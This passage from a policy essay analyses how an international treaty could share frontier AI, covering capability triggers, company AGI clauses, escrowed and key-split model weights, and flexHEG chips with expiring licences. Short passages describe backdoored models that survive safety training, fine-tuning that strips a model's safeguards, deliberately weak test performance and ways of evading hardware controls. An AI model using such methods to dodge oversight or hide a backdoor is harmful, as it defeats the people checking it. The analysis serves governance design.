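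Compute is only a rough guide to capability, though. Finke points out that a cap on compute would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would still improve models. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model that needed 10²⁷ operations when the treaty was signed would need about 1.1 × 10²⁶ two years later, and the leading state could build it while staying well below the compute threshold. MacAskill mentions a more extreme possibility, an efficiency gain of five orders of magnitude within a year, which would reduce the requirement to 10²² operations.

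His draft allows the organisation to change the threshold as algorithms improve. But changing it isn't on the list of major decisions either, so the United States could raise the threshold, or refuse to lower it, with its own votes. A formula that lowered the threshold every year unless members voted to keep it would be harder to abuse. The leading state could still stop just short of the threshold, or argue about what counts toward it, such as the operations used to generate training data with an older model.

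Test scores come closer to what the partners care about, but models soon reach the top of the scale. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle environments that people can solve completely. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

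If a treaty had set its threshold at 80% on ARC-AGI-3, the leading state could truthfully have cited the 62.7% score on 3 September to deny that it owed anything, while its partners could just as truthfully have cited the 99.9% score to claim that it did. If the treaty had several stages, the parties could not have used a saturated test to determine when the later ones had arrived. The foundation also said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, so the partners could not have relied on the test's own makers to support a claim to a share in AGI.

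The state that has to give something up when a milestone is reached also controls most of the evidence of whether it has been reached. It decides which model takes the test, what software the model uses and how much preparation it gets. It can submit an older model, train a model to do badly or publish nothing. OpenAI's GDPval test covers economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, so it comes closer to most definitions of AGI than a mathematics test does. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) points out that Astra's launch materials had no GDPval score. The newsletter accepts that the omission doesn't disprove AGI, and OpenAI may have had an innocent reason. But a government that would have to hand over its AI if the score were high would have an obvious reason to leave the score out.

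Finke sees the same danger in conditions for loosening limits on AI. He expects some companies to try to meet the conditions regardless of their intent, and other actors to spend resources on keeping the limits in place. He also notes that nobody has specified capability levels in a way that would withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

A panel of experts can replace tests that are no longer useful and consider evidence that the drafters never thought of. But experts disagree, especially about AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term". At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", then said he personally thought "we're there". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive also spoke of AGI's arrival. A leading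 state that wanted to contest a panel's verdict could easily find respectable people to quote.

Finke suggests that a council could judge specific questions instead, perhaps a list of problems like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. For a sharing trigger, the question might be whether the system has completed a research project from start to finish without human help.

He would also give a new organisation five years to propose the conditions for lifting limits. That makes sense when nobody yet knows what safe AI development requires. In a sharing agreement, though, the delay would lose the main advantage of a trigger, which is that states can agree on the threshold before they have a good idea of who will cross it.

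### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made this commitment because it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety precautions.

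The Charter does not say who certifies that its conditions are met, so OpenAI would decide whether a rival shared its values and had better-than-even odds of success. It also leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", so the duty still requires a new decision. Managers who preferred to keep competing could always judge the rival too careless or too far from success.

The promise did have some legal support. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* quotes an operating agreement, from before the company's restructuring, that put the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. But OpenAI had also given Microsoft a right that conflicted with the promise. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, had put the assistance clause at the top of his safety demands during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes an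 account in which Altman agreed to the demand, but Amodei then discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. When he confronted Altman, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud. Tech Brew likewise describes it as a veto over the kind of merger that the clause might require. The account relies heavily on the notes of Amodei, who now runs a competitor. Still, partner states would do well to ask whether the leading state has given its contractors or investors rights that conflict with its duty to share.

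In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles that leaves out the promise to step aside (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that OpenAI now has far more influence than it used to, and that it should expect to revise its positions as it learns more. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds, but he gives no test for when such a period has begun. OpenAI hasn't replaced the Charter's text, so the promise may still formally apply.

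### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Under its contract with Microsoft, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring that AGI had arrived, because it could then withhold its technology from its largest investor. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the companies' attempts over several years to make that judgement less one-sided. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI referred to licensing "pre-AGI technologies" but did not say how anyone would know when AGI had arrived. The press later reported that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion.

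Accountants can measure the profits an AI system has earned, but its potential profits can only be forecast. Profit is also a poor measure of a system's power, since a state might have an AI that could disable another country's defences and never sell access to it.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI added an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also made less of their agreement depend on the panel's verdict. Microsoft (2025) announced that its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and cover models made after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. If Microsoft used OpenAI's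 technology to build AGI before a declaration, it would have to stay within compute limits well above the size of the training systems of the time.

The panel arrangement lasted about six months. On 27 February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced new terms, under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a cap. Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it is gone. OpenAI (2026) gave flexibility, certainty and greater predictability as its reasons. In September, on the day he welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", Brockman confirmed that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

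Each company got something from the change. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share and kept a fixed, non-exclusive licence, while OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Two businesses are free to make such a trade, and it may benefit both. In a sharing treaty, the leading state could likewise try to buy out the trigger just before it took effect. By then the duty would have become very valuable, and the partners would be bargaining with a much stronger state.

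### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for managing dangerous AI capabilities, previously included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reason seems to be that a rival could overtake a company that paused alone.

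Anthropic had made the pledge to the public and could change the policy without anyone else's consent. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI do what people intend, wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He was talking about future systems, so the old pledge might not have required a pause then, but it would have given outsiders a standard to hold the company to.

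A leading state might ask for a similar exception, which would suspend its duty to share whenever a rival outside the agreement was close behind. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. If the treaty didn't define "close", the leading state could decide for itself whether seven months qualified.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed limits that several companies would accept together, which might ease the fear of pausing alone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and Brockman call for shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that AI labs would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability. This requirement would still depend on someone measuring those steps.

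### A model clause

Partners could avoid many of these problems with a clause along the following lines. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Part | Term |
|---|---|
| Duty | The leading state gives partners the next agreed share of access or control. |
| Line | The duty begins when a panel finds that the system can meaningfully automate AI research, when a training run passes the compute limit, or on 1 January 2032, whichever comes first. |
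| Compute limit | The limit starts at ten times the largest run at signing and falls by two-thirds every year. |
| Panel | The leading state names three experts, the partners name three, and those six choose three more. Five votes decide. |
| Evidence | The panel tests the project's most capable system, released or not, with any software it likes. A refusal of access counts as a yes. |
| Timing | The duty begins 30 days after a yes, without a vote. If the panel gives no answer within 90 days of a partner's request, that also counts as a yes. |
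| Changes | Every partner must agree to a change, which takes effect a year later. The leading state may not give anyone else a veto over the duty. |

The compute limit would have most of its effect after the second year. By the third, it would be about 0.4 times the compute used in the largest run at signing, so a run as large as that one would exceed it. The limit would therefore apply to a leading state that relied on better algorithms rather than larger runs, but it might also apply to fairly ordinary models if algorithms improved more slowly than the drafters expected.

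The leading state would have two reasons to object. Partners gain from a yes, so their experts may be too quick to give one, and a partner could keep requesting verdicts until the panel agreed. Requiring at least six months between requests would help with the second problem. Solving the first depends on the three experts chosen by the other six. If the six couldn't agree, the treaty would need an outside official to appoint the three.

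Even with those repairs, the panel can only judge systems it knows about, so a secret project would escape it, at least until the 2032 date. The leading state could also hold its system just below the line, prepare to manage without its partners, and then cross the line and break the treaty in the same week. Or it could offer its partners a choice between a weaker clause and no cooperation, and they might accept the weaker clause even though the treaty lets each of them refuse.

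The panel's confirmation that a milestone has been reached does not itself transfer anything. On the day the duty to share begins, the leading state still has the weights, the chips and the engineers, and it can keep them by doing nothing.

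## Escrowed and split model weights

Under weight escrow, a party that the leading state does not solely control holds a copy of the weights and releases it on stated conditions. The main argument for escrow is that if the leading state changed its mind about sharing, it would have to get this copy back rather than refuse to hand one over.

The weights are worth holding in escrow because most of a project's spending goes into producing them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes security researchers who describe weights as the result of costly computing, data and algorithmic work, and who say that in some cases a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. A partner that obtained the weights lawfully would save just as much.

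A partner with its own copy of the weights could also keep using a model through a sudden ban. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models shut out even the cyber defenders of America's international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Washington lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, but partners that held the weights could have kept using the models throughout. A copy protects a partner equally well whether a new president reverses policy or the current one wavers. It gives less protection against a growing American lead, because newer models overtake it.

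### Three ways to hold the weights

With a sealed copy, a trustee stores the weights and hands them to the partners if the leading state breaks the agreement. With a split key, the parties encrypt the weights and divide the decryption key among several holders, a set number of whom must combine their parts to decrypt them. With a live copy, partners run the model in their own data centres from the start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests sending the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each participating country, which could adapt the model and offer access there.

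| Design | Stopping power | Using power |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed copy | None | Once the trustee releases it |
| Split key | For any group large enough to withhold the key, if no other copy exists | For any group large enough to rebuild the key, if it has the encrypted file and enough chips |
| Live copy | None | From the first day |

Businesses already use escrow for software. A bank that relies on a small supplier's program may ask the supplier to deposit the source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the bank if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. Codekeeper, which sells this service, now offers a version for AI. The provider deposits its models, prompts and workflows, and Codekeeper updates the deposit daily and checks it monthly. Customers receive the deposit if the provider becomes insolvent, ends support or commits a material breach. Codekeeper claims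 that standard software escrow can't store, verify or release model weights, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. No government or frontier laboratory appears to have put its weights in escrow for the benefit of other states.

Such an escrow would be harder to enforce than a commercial one, where courts can order the supplier, customer and agent to comply, and a bankrupt supplier has little use for its code. A leading state would be more powerful than the trustee and would be trying to keep its most valuable asset. If the vault were on its territory, the state could forbid the release, so the vault should be outside it.

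The trustee also has to decide whether the leading state has breached the agreement, which that state will probably deny. The agreement could instead require the trustee to release the weights unless the partners confirm every month that the leading state is complying. But then the partners could obtain the weights whenever they liked by refusing to confirm.

### How to split a key

Splitting a key avoids relying on a single trustee. The parties encrypt the weights with a key, which is a long random number, and then divide the key instead of the much larger file. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better way to divide a key than cutting the number into nine pieces. With cut pieces, losing one would make the file unreadable, and each would reveal some of the digits.

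Suppose five officials each hold a share of the secret number 7, and any three of them should be able to recover it together. The arithmetic is modulo 17, so 17 counts as 0 and 23 counts as 6.

1. A dealer picks two random numbers, say 4 and 2, and writes the polynomial *f*(*x*) = 7 + 4*x* + 2*x*². The secret is its value at *x* = 0.
2. The dealer works out *f*(1) to *f*(5), which are 13, 6, 3, 4 and 9 on the clock. Each official gets one of these shares, and the dealer destroys the polynomial.
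3. Any three officials can recover the secret, because only one polynomial of this kind passes through three given points. For the first three officials, the calculation is *f*(0) = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3). That gives 39 − 18 + 3 = 24, which is 7 on the clock.
4. Two officials learn nothing. From their shares of 13 and 6, the first two can work out only that the secret is the third official's share plus 4. That share could be any of the 17 numbers, so the secret could be too.

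The threshold is one more than the number of random terms, so two random terms require three officials. A key that any six of nine holders can rebuild needs five random terms, up to *x*⁵, and nine shares. Five holders together would know no more about the key than an outsider. Real keys are far longer than this one, so they need a larger clock.

The dealer briefly knows the whole key, so partners should not let the leading state's engineers fill that role. The holders can instead use cryptographic methods to generate a key together without any of them ever seeing all of it.

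### A key for nine founders

Forethought proposes to encrypt the shared project's weights and distribute parts to the project's nine founding members, if this is technically feasible. Two-thirds of them would have to agree to decrypt the weights. MacAskill includes this rule in his summary of the plan but not in the draft treaty. The simplest way to carry it out would be to give each founder the complete encrypted file and one of nine key shares, any six of which would decrypt it.

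Any four founders could then block decryption, because the other five would be one share short. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could block it without any of the five English-speaking founders. Any six founders could unlock the file, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six leave out the United States. Each of those 28 groups includes six of the eight partners, so it must contain at least two of the four chip countries and at least two of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The group would also need chips to run the model. Half of the project's computing would be in partner countries, which might be enough if the partners kept control of it.

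A split key is more credible to partners than voting rights. The United States could block a vote on enforcement, but it would hold only one share of the key. If the lock worked, the United States could seize the data centres but could not open the weights file without five of its partners. Six partners could combine their shares without winning a lawsuit or a vote, or persuading anyone to punish the breach, although their governments would need to agree to this within the breakout time.

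For the same reasons, the United States would find the key hard to accept. It would pay for more than half of the project but have no more say over decryption than New Zealand. Four allies could keep it from opening the model during a war, and six could run the model against its wishes. It would therefore lose much of the control that its majority of the votes would give it. The key also conflicts with the draft treaty, under which deploying a model is a major decision that the United States can block. Six partners who ran the model without American consent would breach the treaty, unless it gave them the right to do so after an American breach.

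Negotiators could choose a different threshold or give the United States more shares.

| Key | Who can block | Can partners unlock without the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 9 | Any four founders | Yes, any six of the eight |
| 8 of 9 | Any two founders | Only if all eight agree |
| 9 of 9 | Any founder | No |
| 8 of 12, with four shares for the United States | The United States and one partner, or any five partners | Only if all eight agree |

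Washington would probably prefer the 9-of-9 key or the 12-share version. With the 9-of-9 key, partners could not use the weights after a break with the United States. The 12-share version would leave them some ability to do so, but the United States could remove it by persuading or pressuring a single partner to withhold its share.

### Undeclared copies and unlocked weights

Encrypting one copy of the weights doesn't protect any others. The project's computers hold the weights during training, and an engineer could save them before anyone encrypts them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If the leading state has kept such a copy, its partners can't stop it from using the model by withholding their shares of the key, although six of them can still unlock the encrypted copy. Partners can therefore rely on a split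 key to let them use the model, but they can rely on it to stop the leading state only if they are sure that state has no other copy.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that would encrypt the weights during training. The model would be unusable outside authorised facilities until an oversight body, or several parties acting together, released the key. The paper accepts that this would not stop the laboratory that trained the model from misusing it internally. A leading state that controlled the laboratory could do the same.

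Once the holders agree to use the model, a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run it. Whoever controls that computer can then copy the weights and never need the other holders' consent again. Engineers have three main ways to address this problem, all with drawbacks.

One way to run a model whose weights are split is to compute on the shares without ever rebuilding the weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) puts the slowdown at about a hundredfold even for the best encrypted methods. *Federated Inference* (2026) measured slowdowns of 50 to 200 times on small networks, excluding the time parties spend exchanging data. The survey *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment in which three parties jointly ran a model with 7 billion parameters, taking about five minutes per token (a word or part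 of a word). At that speed a 500-token answer would take about 42 hours, and frontier models are much larger. Secure processors, which decrypt the weights only inside the chip, reduce speed by less than 7% according to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), but partners then have to trust the chips.

Another way is to divide the model. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, imagine that one party holds a network's first layer and another holds the rest. Every request must pass through both parts, so either party can refuse it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the idea to states. In its version, an internationally monitored data centre computes one crucial layer, and a country's own data centres do most of the computation.

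Someone who holds most of a split model could defeat the split by retraining the missing part. Martic and colleagues tested this by erasing single layers from trained networks and measuring how much retraining restored the original performance. The amount needed depended more on the type and position of the missing layer than on its size, and networks trained to play games were harder to repair than those trained to recognise images. These results are upper limits on the retraining required, because a cleverer attacker might need less. A leading state would be an unusually capable attacker, since it would already have the data, chips and engineers that produced the model.

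*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make a working set of pieces harder to collect. The method scrambles neighbouring pieces of the model at regular intervals in ways that cancel out, so pieces from the same moment work together but pieces from different moments do not. On models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, scrambling every 30 seconds added 3% to the response time. An attacker who tried to repair mismatched pieces needed at least 60% of the text required to train the model from scratch. But the method assumes that no participant controls more than a small fraction of the computers. Under MacAskill's plan, half of them would be in the United States, which could collect many matching pieces at once.

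### Checking that the deposit is real

A leading state could deposit a weaker model or a useless file, and encryption would hide the substitution. The surest test is a digital fingerprint, a short number computed from a file. It changes if anyone alters even one weight. If inspectors fingerprint the weights on the project's servers and the result matches the deposited file's fingerprint, the two files are identical. This works only if the leading state gives inspectors access to the right servers.

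Partners who can't inspect the servers can look for signs that a service isn't running the right weights by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2024 audit of nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. At 11 of the 31 services tested, the pattern of answers differed from that of the original weights. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which a tester asks a trusted copy and the suspect service the same questions many times and compares how often each answer appears.

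Partners could use the escrowed weights as the trusted copy when checking the live system. They would unlock the weights briefly at a site both sides had checked, perhaps the kind of mutually verified data centre described in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), and compare the escrowed model's answers with those of the live system.

A match would not prove that the escrowed model is the leading state's best. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) uses a model's answers to decide whether it derives from a particular source model, not whether two files are identical, so a weakened relative of the real model might pass. The leading state could also deposit exactly the model it offers its partners and keep a stronger one for itself, which even a perfect test would miss. Cryptographic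 proofs that an answer came from a particular set of weights would not detect this either. Zhou and colleagues report that these proofs take up to 15 minutes each and have so far worked on models of up to 13 billion parameters.

Even the right file may contain a backdoor. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it sees a certain phrase and then fail or give bad advice, and Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that such backdoors survive standard safety training. Partners are safer if they receive the exact file that the leading state itself uses, because a backdoor would then also put the leading state at risk if a rival learned the phrase.

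### What the weights leave out

The deposit could include the training code, the data and records of failed experiments, to help partners build the next model as well as run this one. Codekeeper similarly stores the software around a model along with the model. But a government would struggle to tell whether the records were complete, and they would leave out what the staff knew but had not written down.

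The parties also have to keep the deposit up to date. A treaty could bar the project from using a new model, even internally, until the partners had received and tested a copy. A missed deposit would then be an early warning of a breach, and the treaty could let the partners unlock the older copies at once. The leading state would still be ahead, but the partners could use those copies before they became more outdated.

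### More copies, more theft

Every extra copy of the weights must also be protected from theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report that found that preventing theft by determined states may be impossible without government help. A thief could also remove a model's safeguards. Zhou and colleagues describe researchers who overcame the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. They did this through a service that OpenAI ran and could monitor, but OpenAI could not monitor a thief who had the weights.

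The risk of theft depends heavily on how the weights are stored. If every site with unencrypted weights independently has a 5% chance of losing them to a thief in a given year, the risk that at least one copy is stolen that year is 5% with one site and 37% with nine. If nine founders instead store only encrypted copies, and each independently has a 5% chance of losing its share of a 6-of-9 key, the chance that a thief gets the six shares needed to decrypt the weights is about one in a million.

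Those odds are too optimistic, because the nine vaults might use the same software or contractor, and a thief could collect shares over many years. The founders can reduce the second danger by regularly replacing all the shares with new ones for the same key. They also have to avoid losing shares, because nobody could open the file if four disappeared.

A leading state has a good argument when it objects to live copies because of theft, but the argument is much weaker against a split key that nobody has used yet. Once the partners unlock the file and run the model in several countries, they face the same risk of theft as with live copies.

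## Chips and data centres that need several governments' consent

A leading state that has secretly kept a copy of the weights still needs chips to run them. If those chips worked only with its partners' consent, the copy would be of little use. This is the idea behind hardware-enforced control, in which the chips or their enclosures enforce the agreed rules.

Locked chips appeal to people who distrust promises because the chips don't depend on lasting goodwill. Their rules would stay the same after an election, and a new head of government who wanted to leave the project could not lift them by decree, because that would require foreign signatures.

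Locks could also make the partners' threats more believable. If the leading state's chips stopped working unless the partners renewed their permission every few months, the partners could carry out a threat by doing nothing. They would still have to withstand pressure to renew, but that would take less resolve than starting a trade war.

### How a flexHEG chip would work

The most detailed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* presented it as a route to "genuinely multilateral control over frontier AI technology". Three papers from April 2025, commissioned by the research funder ARIA, give the details. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic four-part design.

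1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure, together with a small "guarantee processor". Breaking the seal erases the secret keys inside. It could also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip.
2. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that pass through, block them, and encrypt whatever leaves.
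3. The rules are in the guarantee processor's firmware, the low-level software that runs the device. A rule might block training above a certain number of operations unless the model passes a safety test.
4. The guarantee processor installs new rules only if enough of the governments on its list have signed them.

A limit on training operations shows how such a rule could work across thousands of chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each guarantee processor keep a list of the chips that contributed to its data and how many operations each performed, and send the list with the data. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If chip A kept only a running total, it would add B's reported 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own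 work twice. With separate entries for A and B, it gets the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would be only about 30 megabytes.

A developer might try to stop just below the limit, take out the half-trained model and feed it back in as new data. To slow this down, Petrie and Aarne propose a waiting period before unexplained data can enter. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, they calculate that reaching 10²⁷, the threshold in MacAskill's draft treaty, would take at least 30 months.

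The same chips could prevent undeclared copies of the weights by encrypting the weights so that only other approved flexHEG chips could read them. Partners could then run the model privately in their own data centres but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. Petrie and colleagues call this controlled deployment and say the leading developer could not revoke the partners' access. It would avoid much of the theft risk of live copies, although a thief might need to break into only one chip to extract the weights.

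Partners could use flexHEG to limit the size of a training run, but they could not rely on it to enforce a ban on hostile use. Looking for flaws in a computer system, for example, involves much the same computation whether the user means to repair them or exploit them.

### Who can change the rules

Unlike combining the parts of a split key, signing a new rule doesn't require anyone to rebuild a secret. Each government has its own signing key, and every chip stores the matching public keys, which can check signatures but not produce them. The guarantee processor counts the valid signatures, ignoring duplicates and unknown signers, and installs the rule once the count reaches the threshold, such as six of nine.

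An update can also change the list of signers or the number required, so six governments could remove the other three. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different kinds of update. Partners would be wise to set the highest threshold for changes to the list of signers.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect major states to demand a veto. Without one, the others could pass a rule that slowed down the chips one country mainly used, or could force a leading AI developer to share its technology. Partners might want that power, which is a good reason to expect the leading state to refuse it. The drawback of giving everyone a veto is that the government least worried about a danger would decide whether the chips guarded against it.

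Owners might also avoid a stricter rule by never installing it. To prevent this, each firmware version would expire, perhaps after three months, and the chip would stop working unless its owner installed a newer one. A deadlock among the signers would then shut down every chip, so Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of governments, such as a majority, extend the existing version. But those governments could publicly agree to new rules while secretly extending the old ones for their own data centres. Requiring chips to report which version they run would help, as would signing devices that number everything they sign, though nobody has worked out the details.

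Another way to survive a deadlock is a permanent fallback, which the papers call a baseline ruleset. Chips with expired firmware could still do small computations or run models that the signers had already approved. If a partner broke with the leading state, both could keep using approved models. But nobody could force owners to fix a flaw in the fallback rules.

### Expiring licences and kill switches

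A chip with an expiring licence works only while it has a signed permission that is still in date. Petrie and colleagues argue that this is the only reliable way to build a remote off switch. A chip's owner controls which signals reach it and could block an order to stop, but if the owner blocks a new licence, the chip stops working when the old one expires. The chip doesn't have to be online, since an operator can deliver the licence by any channel, including a one-way link that lets no data out.

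The length of the licence determines how quickly a refusal to renew takes effect. If partners discover a breach the day after they renew a three-month licence, the leading state has almost three months of computing left. Weekly licences would shorten the wait, but a late signature could stop a hospital's AI as well as a weapons laboratory's. The firmware should also reject any licence longer than the agreed term. Otherwise a leading state could bully its partners once and get a ten-year licence.

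Forethought's plan does not specify how the founders' kill switches would work or whether one leader could use them alone. If the switches need a signal, the United States could cut the connection to the data centres on its soil before seizing them. Expiring licences would avoid this problem. MacAskill thinks the United States might not accept kill switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns a share of the chips and can destroy only its own. A partner could then keep its chips from being captured, but the leading state would still have the rest.

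The choice between these devices depends partly on what happens when a partner refuses to cooperate, disappears or gives in to threats.

| Arrangement | One partner refuses to act or sign | One partner's government collapses | Leading state coerces one partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch that any founder can use | The others can still use it | The others can still use it | The others can still use it |
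| Licence signed by all nine | Chips stop when the licence expires | Chips stop when the licence expires | It still needs the other seven |
| Licence signed by any six of nine | Chips keep running unless three more refuse | Chips keep running unless three more refuse | It still needs four more partners |
| Licence signed by any one of nine | Chips keep running | Chips keep running | It has no need to, because it can sign for itself |

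Aarne and Petrie suggest a licence that any one of several states can sign, because it protects owners from an unfair shutdown. But it would not restrain a leading state that was one of the signers. Requiring all nine signatures would restrain that state most, but it would also let an outside power stop the project by coercing a single member. If one government collapsed and lost its key, the members might be unable to replace it, because an update that required unanimous approval would also need the lost key. A licence that needs six of the nine signatures seems the most workable compromise, although the four chip countries could still shut everything down by refusing together to sign.

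A leading state that wouldn't give foreigners a veto could instead lock its own chips for a fixed time. Petrie and colleagues describe commitments that even the owner cannot revoke before they expire. Each side could renew well before the end date, so a missed renewal would give the other side some warning. The lock would protect partners from a new head of government until the term ran out, but would give them no say over what happened afterwards.

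### Two keys for a nuclear missile

Britain and the United States shared control of nuclear weapons in a similar way from 1959 to 1963, when the Royal Air Force operated 60 American-built Thor missiles in England. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so that a nuclear strike with the missiles would require both countries' consent.

Britain owned the missiles and ran the bases, while the United States kept custody of the warheads. American officers therefore guarded the warheads on RAF stations, among armed British servicemen. This was probably enough between close allies. Britain also had its own nuclear bombers, so an American refusal would not have left it without a deterrent. Partner states that had closed their own AI projects would have no similar fallback.

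American officials worried more about bases elsewhere in Europe. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who toured some of them with members of Congress in 1960, recalled seeing German aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by one young American sentry with a rifle. The government responded with the permissive action link, a lock inside the weapon that prevents it from arming without a code. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. A host country that overpowered the sentry would still need a code that the United States controlled.

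For AI, the lesson is that a lock built into the hardware protects the hardware's owner better than a guard on another country's base. But the United States built the missile locks itself, to protect weapons it had stationed abroad. In a shared AI project, the leading state would host many of the chips and its companies would probably design them, so its partners would be relying on locks made by the country those locks were meant to restrain.

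### What the leading state could promise

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two promises that such chips might support. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, a state would not get far ahead of the others in AI. Under a sovereignty guarantee, it could get ahead but would not use its lead to threaten their security, for example by making their nuclear deterrents useless.

An offer to share a frontier project is a form of balance-of-power guarantee. In principle, chips could block a new model until the project had shared it with named partners. Aarne and Petrie consider this technically difficult without a trusted third party, which would play much the same role as an escrow agent. They think states would more likely enforce sharing by other means, such as a mutual veto, in which each bloc can disable much of the other's computing. They don't expect blocs to use the veto often, but a state that was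 falling behind could threaten to use it to make the leading state slow down or share.

The leading state would much prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee, because it could then keep most of the benefits of its lead. Its promise would be hard to check, since partners would eventually have to monitor nearly all its research for weapons that nobody had foreseen. By the time such a weapon appeared, the partners might be too weak to object. Aarne and Petrie therefore think lagging states may press for a balance-of-power guarantee while they still have leverage. They describe both ideas as radical and speculative.

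To test whether an agreement would hold, they model a race between two blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If winning is worth *W*, the chance of a catastrophe in a race is *d*, and the first bloc to defect wins with probability *q*, the agreement is stable when

*W*(1 − *d*)*q* < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, defecting is worthwhile only for a bloc with more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%. The model gives both blocs the same chances, but a leading state might reasonably put its chance of winning above either threshold. The model may fit two close rivals better than a leading state and partners that have given up their own projects.

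Aarne and Petrie also conclude that an agreement would probably be more stable if it only verified what chips were doing than if the chips enforced the rules. If one side broke a verification agreement, the other could start racing as soon as it noticed. If the chips enforced the rules, a state that had found a way around the locks could race while its rivals' chips were still locked, and could refuse to sign the update that would unlock them. This is a serious objection to hardware-enforced control.

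### Designing a lock that rivals would trust

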